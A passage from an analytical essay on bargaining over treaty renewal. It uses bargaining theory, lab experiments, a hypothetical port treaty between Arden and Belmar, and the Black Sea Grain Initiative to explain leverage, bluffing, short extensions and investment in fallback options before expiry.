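Many real cases will fall between a lapse that the members can easily reverse and one that they can't. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a formula for this. If a party has nothing while talks continue and would have f after a breakdown, its baseline is λf/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which outside events end the talks and ρ is the yearly rate at which the party discounts the future. Suppose λ is 10 per cent and ρ is 5 per cent for both members, and treat the earlier figures as totals instead of yearly amounts. Each member's baseline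 is then two-thirds of its fallback. If A would have 50 after a breakdown and B would have 10, their baselines are about 33 and 7, and A gets about 63 out of 100. A would get 70 if breakdown were the only reason to avoid delay, and 50 if there were no risk of breakdown.

Patience also matters. When the main pressure to settle is that delay makes a deal worth less, each side's share of the surplus is inversely proportional to its discount rate. If A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent, A gets two-thirds of the surplus. A government that needs a treaty in force before a spring election is probably in B's position.

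A member's payoff during the talks may also decline as they drag on. Barth, in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, models a strike in which workers' payoffs fall over time. The resulting wage is a weighted average of the standard bargaining solution and the workers' outside option, so the option affects the wage even when it is too poor for them to take. A state that can operate for a year on spare parts bought under the old treaty resembles a striker living on savings, so its permanent alternatives would affect the bargaining from the start.

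Nash's solution seems the better first estimate for most treaties, because governments generally keep negotiating after a lapse and already have most of what their fallback offers while they negotiate. The outside-option principle fits a member whose alternative is to join a rival organisation that would not let it return to the treaty.

### When the fallback is another deal

A member's alternative is often an agreement with somebody else, and its value then depends on a second negotiation. Abreu and Manea study a seller with one good and two possible buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it at a smaller amount, l. In each round, the seller chooses which buyer to approach, and chance decides whether the seller or that buyer names a price. The outside-option principle predicts that the seller will trade with the higher-value buyer at a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger.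 If h is 100 and l is 70, the price should be 70.

Abreu and Manea prove that if the parties are patient enough and can take past rounds into account, the seller can end up with any price between 50 and 100, not only 70. The price can fall to 50 if everybody expects that, when talks with one buyer fail, the seller will go back to that same buyer, because neither buyer then has much fear of losing the good to the other. It can rise towards 100 if the buyer who values the good more expects that refusing a high price will send the seller into long and fruitless talks with the rival. To restore the price of 70, Abreu and Manea have to rule out both patterns.

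The leverage Arden gets over Belmar from Calder's contract offer depends partly on what Belmar expects Arden to do after a quarrel. If Arden has always come back to Belmar before, the offer may give it little leverage, however good the terms are.

### Evidence from experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the two theories against each other in the laboratory. The first, which is common practice, puts outside options into Nash's formula as the disagreement payoffs. The second predicts that an outside option has no effect unless a bargainer would otherwise take it. In the earlier example, where A would have 50 without a deal, the first method gives A 70 and the second gives A 50, a difference that is easy to detect. The second theory's prediction performed well compared with the first's. This is evidence about alternatives that a party gets by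 leaving, like Calder's contract. It is not evidence against counting the income from Arden's harbour as a disagreement payoff, because Arden would have that income during the talks.

*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied four things in combination: how fast the prize lost value, whether players had an outside option, how likely the game was to end after a disagreement, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the predictions of game theory, and players often reached inefficient outcomes. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference.

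Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, tested how far people exploit a strong bargaining position. Subjects earned their fallbacks rather than being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half the sum being divided, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Some subjects made simultaneous demands and others bargained freely. Overall, subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

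Governments have expert advisers and far more at stake than experimental subjects, so they may exploit a good fallback more fully. But they have to defend a deal at home, and an equal division is easy to explain. The formulas are therefore a better guide to which member gains from an improved fallback than to how much it gains. Kahn and Murnighan's results also suggest that a member with no good alternative may hold out for too much and lose a treaty that was worth saving.

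### Several holdouts at once

When every member has a veto, a deal is possible only if the members' lapse values sum to no more than V. If n members split the surplus equally, each gets its own lapse value plus 1/n of what is left. Raising one member's lapse value by one unit then raises its share by 1 − 1/n and lowers every other member's share by 1/n. A state therefore keeps half of any improvement in its fallback when there are two members, and nine-tenths when there are ten, because the other nine each lose a tenth of that improvement.

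Suppose that A, B and C share a treaty worth 100 and now receive 40, 35 and 25. Their lapse values are 50, 40 and 5. A needs 10 more to renew and B needs 5 more. C can give up 20 before it would prefer lapse, so it can satisfy both. If B's lapse value rises to 46, B needs 11 more. C could still satisfy either A or B alone, but together they need 21, so the treaty lapses. A and B are competing for the same 20, so each benefits if the other's fallback is poor. B's better fallback also means that A doesn't get the concession of 10 or more that it could otherwise have won.

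Bargaining theory predicts much less about how three members will divide a surplus than about how two will. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a sum and all three must agree. If the players value a share received in the next round at least half as much as the same share now, every possible division is an equilibrium. If a player proposes more for herself than the others expected, expectations change so that a player she offered less than half will receive everything in the next round if he refuses, and so he refuses. The theory therefore doesn't imply that three or more members with vetoes will split a surplus equally, although that is a convenient assumption.

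Groups of members may have fallbacks too. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's theory to bargaining where some parties can leave together. As in Nash's theory, what each party would have on its own counts in the baseline, but a group's alternative only sets a minimum for the group's combined share. Suppose three identical members share 100 and would have nothing on their own, so each gets about 33. If A and B could sign a treaty without C worth 60 to them together, nothing would change, because they already get 67 between them. If it were worth 80 and they could divide it as they liked, they would leave unless they got at least 80 here, so the division would become 40, 40 and 20.

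The analysis so far has taken each lapse value as fixed. Nash's simplest case likewise assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent. But what a state has after a treaty ends usually depends on what the other states then do. Vohra and Ray show how much this matters with an example in which three identical countries decide how much to spend on controlling pollution. Every country benefits equally from each unit of control, but the country that provides it bears the cost. The payoffs are as follows.

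| What the countries do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 |
| Each acts alone | 2.67 |
| Two cooperate and one stays out | 2.89 to each of the two, 3.50 to the one outside |

If one country leaves, the other two do better by continuing to cooperate than by giving up, so the one that left benefits from their clean air at little cost. Each country can therefore expect about 3.50 from leaving. Keeping all three in an agreement would take 10.49 in total, but full cooperation is worth only 10.39, so no way of dividing it is enough. This is true even though the countries can pay each other any amount and full cooperation produces more than any other arrangement.

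The result depends on what happens after one country refuses to renew. If its refusal ended cooperation for good, each country would have only 2.67 without a treaty. These lapse values would add up to 8, leaving a surplus of about 2.4 to divide, and renewal would be easy. But if everyone expects the other two to sign a new treaty the next day, each country's lapse value is 3.50 and the original treaty cannot survive. A member that promises to keep cooperating with the others whatever happens may therefore make holding out more attractive.

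In Vohra and Ray's example of three firms racing to make a discovery, a firm that leaves does badly because it faces the combined research of the other two. A lone firm therefore has little leverage, but a pair of firms can have a good deal. The consortium survives by dividing its gains unequally among firms that started out identical. In their example of a cartel of three identical firms, if one firm leaves, the other two also stop cooperating, which removes the first firm's reason to leave.

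### Terms that members cannot divide

All these calculations assume that members can transfer value in any amount. In the earlier example, the treaty gives A 40 and B 60, while lapse gives them 50 and 10, so any payment from B to A between 10 and 50 would save the treaty. But A's parliament might refuse money and insist on hosting the treaty's headquarters, which are now in B. If moving them would raise A's annual value by 25 and lower B's by 55, A would have 65 and B would have 5, so B would prefer lapse. A would refuse a clean extension, B would refuse to move the headquarters, and the treaty would end. Yet their combined value would be 100 under a clean extension and 70 with the headquarters moved, compared with 60 after lapse.

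They could get around this by taking turns hosting the headquarters. If A hosted it for four to nine years in every ten, both would do at least as well as under lapse. They could also add a second issue on which B can give A something that A values more than B does.

Having only a few possible packages makes agreement harder, even when several of them would suit both sides. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if two very patient players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium, because a player who holds out for one more cent loses less than a cent from the delay. The larger the smallest possible concession, the less patient the players need to be for this to happen. Two governments choosing among three draft treaties may therefore each hold out for the one they like best, even though both would accept any of the three.

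## Bluffs, deadlines and short extensions

In the models so far, each government knows what the others would have without the treaty. Belmar can see Arden's new harbour from across the bay, but only Arden has the surveys of how fast the channel is silting up. Arden would get better terms if its harbour were good, so it will say the harbour is good whatever the surveys found.

### Paying a bluffer or losing the treaty

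Suppose the harbour is either excellent, giving Arden a lapse value of 15 million crowns a year, or useless, giving it a lapse value of 3 million. The shared port still earns 20 million, of which Arden receives 7 million and Belmar 13 million. Belmar's lapse value is 2 million. On the last day of the term, Arden announces that it will sign only for 16 million a year. Belmar has time for one reply.

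| Belmar's reply | If Arden is bluffing | If Arden is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a clean extension | Arden 7, Belmar 13 | Lapse: Arden 15, Belmar 2 |
| Pay what Arden demands | Arden 16, Belmar 4 | Arden 16, Belmar 4 |

If Belmar pays a bluffer, it gives 9 million a year to a partner that would have signed for 7 million. If it refuses a sincere Arden, the port closes, even though both states would have preferred Arden's terms to no treaty. When Belmar thinks the two cases are equally likely, insisting on a clean extension is worth 7.5 million to it on average, and paying is worth 4 million. Belmar is therefore right to refuse, even though half the time it will lose a treaty that both states wanted.

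Let p be the probability that Arden is sincere, L what Belmar would lose if the treaty lapsed instead of continuing on its present terms, and k the extra amount Arden demands. Belmar should pay if k < pL. Here L is 11 million and k is 9 million, so p must be above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If Arden instead claims to have a modest harbour worth 8 million and asks for 9 million in total, k is only 2 million, and Belmar should pay if p is above about 18 per cent. A bluff is therefore more likely to work if the demand is small.

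### What makes a refusal believable

A government's claim that it is content with lapse, like some American statements about New START, is weak evidence on its own, because a bluffing government would say the same. Actions are better evidence when they would hurt a bluffer more than a government that is willing to let the treaty lapse. If Arden hires harbour pilots and signs contracts with shipping lines for the month after expiry, it is spending money that it would waste if it meant to renew. Such preparations may also raise Arden's lapse value, which would give it leverage even if Belmar knew exactly what they cost.

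Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. A house buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits a large sum if he pays more than a certain price. A seller who learns of the bet knows that asking for more is pointless, however much the buyer wants the house. Arden's prime minister could similarly promise on television to resign rather than sign for less than 9 million. Arden would still have a lapse value of 3 million, but she might now personally prefer lapse to a clean extension. Belmar then has to judge whether she would keep the promise, which may be easier than judging the harbour. The danger is that Belmar's prime minister makes his own promise the same evening, and neither can then sign anything the other could accept.

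A legislature can limit a government in the same way without any promise. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a game at two tables, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who must approve the result. His term for the set of deals those people would approve is the "win-set". A smaller win-set makes agreement less likely, but it helps the negotiator who has it, because she can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything less generous. If Arden's parliament will not approve less than 9 million, Belmar has to choose between 9 million and lapse. Governments have an incentive to exaggerate the opposition at home, but the other side can partly check their claims against votes and speeches in parliament.

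An elected leader who dislikes the treaty can credibly threaten to walk away even without a hostile parliament. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) gives a formal model of this willingness. In the model, a foreign government pays a domestic government to take part in a joint project. Before the two renegotiate, an election may bring a different party to power, and a shock such as a recession changes how much everyone in the domestic country values the project. Let v be the domestic government's valuation before the shock, λ the shock, s the payment already agreed, and F the project's value to the foreign government.

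If v + λ + s is zero or more, the domestic government would continue under the existing terms. The foreign government knows this and refuses to pay more. If v + λ + s is negative but v + λ + F is not, the domestic government would really quit, but there is still a surplus to share, so it wins a higher payment. If v + λ + F is also negative, the project ends. A higher payment therefore depends on the same two conditions as Arden's leverage in the port treaty.

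The paper illustrates this with v = −1, s = 0.5, F = 2 and a shock that is equally likely to take any value from −1.5 to 1.5. The table adds the same calculation for a more hostile government.

| Domestic government's valuation (v) | Existing terms continue | It wins better terms | Project ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| −1.5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The more hostile government is no more likely to win better terms, and it loses the project twice as often. Its advantage is that it can renegotiate when the friendlier government would have had to carry on for 0.5. The paper also proves that a hostile government is less likely to reach a first agreement, but gets a higher payment if it does. Margaret Thatcher's rebate on Britain's payments to the European budget in 1984 fits the pattern. She reportedly obtained it only by threatening to withhold Britain's whole contribution.

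In the model, a voter whose view of the project is midway between those of the two parties prefers the hostile party, because it will bargain harder. This reason weakens as the existing terms become more generous, so a hostile government that wins good terms makes its own re-election less likely. A foreign government that fears a hostile successor may therefore offer a friendly government more than it needs to just before an election.

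The standard prediction about hostile legislatures, called the Schelling conjecture, is that a friendly government gets better terms when a hostile party that must approve the deal becomes more extreme. Elections can also reverse this effect. If the hostile party must win an election before it can act, it may lose by becoming more extreme. The foreign government then has less to fear from it, and in some conditions offers the friendly government less.

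Everyone in this model knows everyone else's valuations, so nobody bluffs. That assumption roughly holds for a leader with a long record of opposing a treaty, but not for one who first objected to it in the year it was due to expire.

### Why concessions come late

Both governments keep receiving a treaty's benefits until it expires, so delay before then hurts them much less than delay in a strike hurts workers and employers. A government that concedes early gives up the chance that the other will back down first, and also shows that it is anxious. Both therefore have reason to wait until refusing an offer would mean letting the treaty lapse. A government that makes an offer in the last hours gains something like a setter's power, but leaves no time to correct a misjudgment.

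Waiting is riskier when a concession takes time to carry out. Belmar can promise money on the last evening and pay it the next morning, but it can't change its customs law overnight. If Arden wants the law changed, Belmar can offer only a promise, which Arden can't enforce once it has signed for ten years. A short extension solves this problem by giving Belmar time to pass the law while leaving Arden free to refuse the next renewal if Belmar doesn't.

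A short extension also lets the reluctant member demand more later if its prospects improve. Suppose Arden's lapse value is 8 million now and is equally likely to be 4 million or 12 million next year. If Arden renews for ten years at the current value, it gets 8 million a year. If it renews for one year and its prospects improve, it can then insist on at least 12 million. If they worsen, the existing terms should hold, because Belmar would lose far too much from lapse to threaten it for a lower payment. From the second year on, Arden can therefore expect at least 10 million a year on average instead of 8 million. Belmar bears the cost, and in the meantime it cannot promise its shippers a port for longer than a year.

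### The Black Sea Grain Initiative

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped most of Ukraine's grain exports by sea. On 22 July 2022 Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye agreed to let grain ships leave three Ukrainian ports under joint inspection. The UN Secretariat signed a separate memorandum with Russia on the same day, promising to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets.

Paragraph H of the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* set a term of 120 days, with automatic extension for the same period unless a party gave notice that it intended to terminate or modify the agreement. Formally, the default was continuation, but any party could change it to lapse by giving notice, and the clause did not require reasons or a minimum notice period. Because notice of intent to modify was enough, a party could stop the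 extension just by asking for different terms. Russia therefore had almost the same veto as if every extension had needed its signature. In its *Press release on the Istanbul agreements* (2023), Russia's Foreign Ministry described the rule that way, saying that the deal could not continue past July without the consent of all three parties.

The deal also depended on Russia's continued cooperation. Russian inspectors helped check the ships, and Russia had promised not to attack them. No extension clause could provide either if Russia stopped cooperating. Automatic extension meant Russia had to object openly if it wanted the deal to end. This protected the other parties against delay and inattention, but not against a party willing to object.

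Russia tried a different threat before the first term ended. On 29 October 2022 it suspended its participation, accusing Ukraine of using the corridor to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, and demanded an end to all restrictions on its food and fertiliser exports. Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN kept the ships sailing, and Russia returned four days later. OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, judged in *Russia returns to the grain deal* (2022) that Russia could not have attacked the ships without risking conflict with Türkiye and criticism from the global South. According to Bloomberg's *Ukraine Latest* (2022), Russia said it had received written guarantees from Ukraine about the corridor, but Prokopenko (2023) wrote in *How the Ukraine Grain Deal Went From Boon to Burden* that it had to settle for verbal assurances from Türkiye.

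Before the first renewal, in November, Russia wanted the release of its fertiliser held in European ports, the reopening of a pipeline that carried its ammonia to the Ukrainian coast, and the lifting of sanctions on its state agricultural bank. It agreed to another 120 days without changes in scope, and by the following March it had won none of the three, according to Prokopenko.

At the second renewal, in March 2023, Türkiye also had leverage. A few days before the term ended, Turkish customs stopped clearing goods in transit to Russia, including goods under Western sanctions, and resumed the day after Russia announced that it would renew. Türkiye gave no official explanation, so the connection is an inference, though a natural one.

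Russia renewed the deal for only 60 days, although paragraph H provided for another 120. DW's *Black Sea grain deal extended, UN says* (2023) reported that the UN announced the extension on the day the deal was due to expire but gave no length, and that Russia and Ukraine issued conflicting statements about it. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on Istanbul agreements* (2023), nobody formally objected to the shorter term. Objecting would have been risky, since Russia could have responded by giving notice to end the deal.

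The ministry then set five conditions for the next extension:

- reconnecting the agricultural bank to SWIFT, the international network for payment messages;
- resuming supplies of farm machinery and parts;
- lifting restrictions on insurance and access to ports;
- reopening the ammonia pipeline;
- unblocking the foreign assets of Russian food and fertiliser companies.

On 13 April Russia said it would not extend the deal beyond 18 May without progress on these points (Faulconbridge, 2023, *Russia Says Black Sea Grain Deal May Be Nearly Over*). In May it nevertheless agreed to extend the deal unchanged for two months, saying it was responding to appeals from others, chiefly Türkiye. The new term ran to 17 July, which the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the situation around the Istanbul Agreements* (2023) called the end of the planned 120-day cycle. Russia had divided one ordinary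 term in two and so gained an extra date on which to threaten lapse, without conceding anything in the deal's terms.

Russia did receive some help during the year. In the United Nations' *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023), António Guterres listed American and British licences for trade in food and fertiliser, an exemption from EU sanctions that allowed some fertiliser companies to recover assets, and a payment channel for the agricultural bank through JP Morgan. The UN had also helped unblock over 70 per cent of the frozen assets on a list Russia had submitted. Russia maintained that none of its five conditions had been fully met. The memorandum had promised this kind of help from the start, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from Russia's threats.

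The states that would lose most from lapse could not supply most of what Russia wanted. The EU, the United States and Britain controlled the sanctions, and none of them was a party to the deal. Ukraine controlled its part of the ammonia pipeline, but according to Prokopenko it wanted a full exchange of prisoners in return, which Russia refused. In June 2023 Russia accused Ukraine of blowing the pipeline up. Belmar can pay Arden from its own share of the port's income, whereas Ukraine had to hope that other governments would make the concessions Russia wanted.

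Shortly before the July deadline, Guterres proposed that Russia let the deal continue for several months while the EU connected a subsidiary of the agricultural bank to SWIFT. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the proposal unworkable and an empty promise (*Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements*, 2023). On 17 July Russia objected under paragraph H, and the deal ended the next day. Russia said it would consider returning once it had concrete results.

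The offer came late and would have taken months to carry out, which weakens any concession. But extending the deal for a few months would have been a small concession by Russia compared with the earlier extensions, and Russia could have objected again if the EU failed to deliver. Its refusal suggests that by July it placed little value on the deal itself, or no longer expected to gain much by threatening to end it. Russia also had little reason to worry that a lapse would hurt its own trade, since according to Guterres its grain exports were high and its fertiliser exports had nearly recovered.

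### Threats that wear out

Some analysts had thought Russia's position weak all along. In March 2023 Prokopenko argued that Moscow needed its partners in the deal far more than they needed Moscow, and that they could carry on without its consent. OSW had expected Ukrainian exports to continue through Türkiye even if Russia refused to renew. On this view, each empty threat makes the next one less believable and gives the other parties more time to prepare for the deal to lapse.

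The port treaty can show how quickly a threat might lose credibility. Suppose Belmar initially thinks Arden is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. A bluffer always renews in the end, and a sincere Arden renews half the time, in the hope of a later concession. The probability that Arden is sincere falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one empty threat, to 1/5 after a second, and to 1/9 after a third. With 11 million at stake, the most Belmar should pay to keep the treaty falls from 5.5 million to about 1.2 million after three threats.

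This does not make the treaty safer, because if Arden was sincere all along, Belmar now offers it less, and Arden eventually lets the treaty lapse. Something like this may have happened in July 2023. Russia had threatened not to renew before each of the three renewals and then agreed, so its partners had some reason to doubt the fourth threat, which it carried out.

Letting the deal lapse did not win Russia better terms. On 10 August 2023 Ukraine announced its own corridor along the western coast of the Black Sea, near Romania and Bulgaria. The corridor carried 4.8 million tonnes of food in December, more than in the best month of the deal, according to Grainews' *Ukraine’s Dec Black Sea food exports top U.N.-brokered deal at its peak* (2024). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has exported 150m tonnes of cargo* (2025) put the corridor's total at 90 million tonnes of grain in a little over two years,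 compared with about 33 million tonnes of food in the single year of the deal. But CSIS's *Setting the Record Straight on Ukraine’s Grain Exports* estimated that Ukraine's total exports of grain and oilseed products in the 2023–24 season were still over 2 million tonnes below those of either of the previous two seasons.

Planning was only part of the reason, because the corridor worked only as long as Russia could not stop the ships. Ukraine believed that it had driven Russian forces out of the western Black Sea, and this raised its lapse value more than any contract with a shipping line could have. That protection did not last, and in 2026 the two countries attacked each other's merchant shipping so heavily that grain exports from both nearly stopped (Epureanu and Mereminskaya, 2026, *Reaping what they sow*). In September 2026 Russia exported 300,000 tonnes of grain through the Black Sea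 and the Sea of Azov, down from 4.74 million a year earlier. Exports through Ukraine's ports fell from 2.1 million tonnes to 810,000 (Good, 2026, *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports*).

Russia and Ukraine would both export far more grain under a new agreement. Yet a Russian Foreign Ministry official said in October that there was no prospect of reviving the old one (The Moscow Times, *No Prospect of Reviving Black Sea Grain Deal, Russian Diplomat Says*, 2026). Epureanu and Mereminskaya describe the Kremlin as still trying to win a war of attrition. If Russia counts Ukraine's lost exports as a gain, going without a deal is worth more to it than its own export figures suggest.

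## How members prepare for expiry

Ukraine opened its own shipping corridor only after the grain deal had lapsed. Members of a treaty with a known end date can start building an alternative years before it expires, and may have reason to do so even if they expect to renew. The earlier examples took Arden's new harbour as given and left out Arden's decision to pay for it.

### Investing in the treaty or in the alternative

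A party that invests before a negotiation often has to share the benefit with partners who paid nothing, so it invests less than would be best for everyone. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The port treaty can illustrate it with two periods. In the first period, which is the last year of the term, Arden has money for one project. In the second, the two states renew the treaty and split the bargaining surplus equally.

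The port earns V = 20 million crowns a year, and the lapse values are a = 3 million for Arden and b = 2 million for Belmar. The equal-split formula simplifies to (V + a − b)/2, which gives Arden 10.5 million. If Arden adds a million to the port's income, it gains half a million at renewal. It gains the same amount by adding a million to its own lapse value, even though it never uses the alternative.

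The table compares four projects that cost Arden the same amount. The shares are in millions a year, before that cost.

| Arden's project | What it changes | Arden's share | Belmar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Dredge the shared channel | Port earns 6 more | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Build a private quay | Arden's lapse value rises by 8 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Buy pilot boats that Arden could use anywhere | Port earns 6 more, and Arden's lapse value rises by 6 | 16.5 | 9.5 |
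| Put cranes on Belmar's shore | Port earns 6 more, and Belmar's lapse value rises by 6 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

If Arden has to choose between dredging the channel and building the quay, it builds the quay. Dredging would give the two states 6 million more a year to share, while the quay gives them nothing as long as they renew the treaty. Arden's first choice is the boats, because it could take them home if the treaty lapsed. It would never pay for the cranes, although they would add as much to the port's income as the boats.

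Timing also affects how much a member gains from contributing to the common project. Suppose Arden dredges in the first year of the term, and the treaty lets it keep the extra income until expiry. It then receives the full 6 million a year for nine years and 3 million a year after that. If it dredges in the last year, it can expect only the 3 million a year. We should therefore expect members to contribute less to the common project as the end date approaches, while the return on a private alternative comes at renewal.

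Belmar can also prepare. Suppose either state can spend 1 million a year on an alternative that raises its lapse value by 4 million. After that expense, each state receives the following amounts.

| | Belmar builds nothing | Belmar builds |
|---|---|---|
| Arden builds nothing | Arden 10.5, Belmar 9.5 | Arden 8.5, Belmar 10.5 |
| Arden builds | Arden 11.5, Belmar 7.5 | Arden 9.5, Belmar 8.5 |

Each state gains 1 million by building, whatever the other does. If both build, the two alternatives cancel out in the negotiation, and each state is 1 million worse off than if neither had built.

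These figures depend on the equal split. Under the outside-option principle, a state gains nothing from an alternative that commits it elsewhere unless that alternative is worth more than the share the state would get anyway, so the state would build either a large alternative or none. National AI programmes and Russia's planned space station are large alternatives broadly of this kind, though their owners have other reasons to want them.

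### Climate treaties and the next negotiation

Harstad (2010) studied the hold-up problem in climate treaties in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2012. In each period of his model, identical countries first invest in green technology and then decide how much to emit. A country's energy use is the sum of its emissions and the energy its technology supplies. The total stock of greenhouse gases harms every country. A treaty can cap emissions but cannot dictate investment, because outsiders would find it hard to check what a country spends on technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 likewise capped emissions and left investment to each government.

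Let k be the cost of a unit of technology, q the fraction of it that survives into the next period, δ the discount factor, and n the number of countries. A country that buys a unit now can buy less next period, which saves it δqk in today's money. If the treaty has already fixed next period's caps, the country keeps the whole saving, so the unit's net cost is (1 − δq)k. If the countries have yet to negotiate those caps, the others will press this country to accept a tighter one, so it keeps only 1/n of the saving and the net cost is (1 − δq/n)k.

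With k = 100, δq = 0.8 and ten countries, the real cost of investment is 20 in the middle of a long treaty and 92 in its last period. Investment therefore stays at the efficient level until the last period and then falls. To counteract this, the best treaty sets stricter caps near the end, since a country with fewer emission rights needs more technology. For the same reason, a short treaty should be stricter than a long one.

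Very short agreements can leave every member worse off than having no treaty. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad 2016) models countries that negotiate caps in every period after they have invested in technology. Because they expect the coming deal to reduce the damage from climate change, they have less reason to invest, and they can invest even less than they would without a treaty. They are more likely to end up worse off when there are many countries and when technology is expensive and long-lasting. They would then do better to rule out negotiations in advance, but they could not keep that commitment, because they all gain from a deal once they have invested.

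Arden's quay strengthens its position in the port treaty, but in Harstad's model green technology weakens a country's position when the alternative to a new agreement is no treaty at all. The technology replaces emissions one for one, and without a treaty every country would use the same amount of energy, however much of the technology it owned. A country that has invested heavily is therefore no better prepared for lapse than its neighbours, but it can cut emissions more cheaply, so they ask it to cut more. Harstad's example, reported by the solar industry website PVBuzz, is Denmark, which had invested heavily in wind power before the European Union negotiated how to divide its emission cuts. Poland, which had little renewable energy, argued that cutting would be easier for Denmark.

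The incentive reverses if the old caps stay in force until the countries agree on new ones. A country with plenty of windmills can live with strict caps, while one without them badly needs looser caps and has to make concessions to get them. Countries therefore invest in technology to gain bargaining power. Harstad shows that if the old caps are strict enough, investment and emissions both reach their efficient levels. To outsiders, governments would seem to keep making ambitious promises and then going back on them.

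He therefore advises countries to make commitments long and renegotiate them before they expire, as they do with many trade agreements. If commitments have to expire, their best length depends on a trade-off he describes in *On International Cooperation* (2024). A longer term delays the hold-up problem but fixes the caps before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. The best term is longer when technology is costly and durable or when other countries can easily copy it, and shorter when the future is more uncertain. If uncertainty is low enough, the commitments should never expire. The model gives no general figure in years. Kyoto's first commitment period lasted five years and its second lasted eight, and governments update their Paris Agreement pledges every five years.

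These results assume that all countries take part and keep to their caps, but only 37 countries committed to cuts under Kyoto, and Canada later withdrew. Harstad finds that short agreements can be useful when countries can stay out. If one country refuses to join, the members can sign a short agreement and wait for it to come back. The short agreement reduces investment, which also hurts the country that stayed out, so refusing to join becomes less attractive. The threat of a short agreement can therefore hold together a larger group, which then signs a long treaty.

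### Finite terms as insurance

The hold-up problem favors long terms, while uncertainty about future gains, which Koremenos uses to explain end dates, favors short ones. She models this uncertainty in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), where states learn what they gain from a treaty only by living under it. In the simplest version, two states choose between a single two-period agreement and two one-period agreements, with a renegotiation in between to restore the division of gains they originally intended.

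Suppose a treaty will turn out to be worth either 4 million or 16 million a year to Arden, with equal probability, and Belmar will get the rest of the 20 million. Both states dislike risk, and each values an income by its square root. The gamble has an average value of (2 + 4)/2 = 3 to each state, the same as a certain 9 million a year. If renegotiation can restore an equal division of 10 million each, it is worth up to 1 million a year to each state. A finite term therefore insures both states against an unequal division, at the cost of renegotiating.

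The insurance is worth less when other events obscure the treaty's effects. If Arden's income falls after a bad harvest and a war, its government may not be able to tell whether the treaty also contributed. Koremenos calls this "noise", and it makes a single long agreement more attractive.

In this model, a renegotiation reflects what the states have learned and leaves their bargaining power unchanged, so building a harbour would gain Arden nothing. In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002), states instead expect their relative power to change in ways they cannot predict, and they choose the treaty's length and renegotiation provisions accordingly. The main case is coffee, where the members revised the export quotas as the balance among producers changed. The quotas also determined how many votes each exporter had, so a growing producer stuck with its old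 quota would have been short of both income and influence.

The United States, the largest importer in the coffee agreements, came to need them less. It had accepted a cartel because it feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin Latin American economies and lose it allies in the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it would probably not have joined an agreement without an end date. Once those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over, it no longer had a reason to support the quotas. Koremenos considers the end of the system a success because the problem had been solved. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, call it a failure and blame incomplete membership and the members' conflicting aims.

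### What a rising state asks for at signature

Koremenos assumes that states do not know whose power will grow. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer considers a state that expects to become stronger. If it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave, it gives up the better deal it could demand later. It will therefore ask for either a larger share from the start or an easy way out, such as an end date or a withdrawal clause. Meyer uses this to explain why weak agreements often develop into stricter ones, and why multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave.

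Suppose Arden foresees, when signing a ten-year treaty, that it will have a harbour worth 8 million a year by the time the treaty expires. It would receive 7 million a year for ten years and, with an equal split at renewal, 13 million a year for the next twenty. Ignoring interest, that averages 11 million a year. Belmar can offer Arden 11 million a year for a fixed thirty years, or pay 7 million a year at first and accept the ten-year term.

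The longer treaty has a further advantage if Arden would build the harbour only for leverage. If the harbour cost 2 million a year over those twenty years, Arden would average about 9.7 million a year after paying for it. Both states would then do better with a thirty-year treaty that gave Arden 10 million a year and under which Arden did not build the harbour. But they would have to agree on this at the start, when Belmar may doubt that Arden would build the harbour and Arden may not trust Belmar to pay for thirty years.

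Negotiators seem to consider whether they might need to exit a treaty later. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Some treaties allow a party to leave at any time, and others only after a period of five years to several decades. The strictest renew automatically if a party misses a set window for giving notice. Democracies that export capital tended to agree to longer commitments with less democratic partners. Huikuri and Shim argue that these democracies wanted to bind governments they did not trust, but preferred flexibility elsewhere because they might one day need new regulations or become importers of capital. This supports Meyer only indirectly, because the study measured how democratic the partners were, not how fast they expected to grow.

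### Evidence from investment treaties

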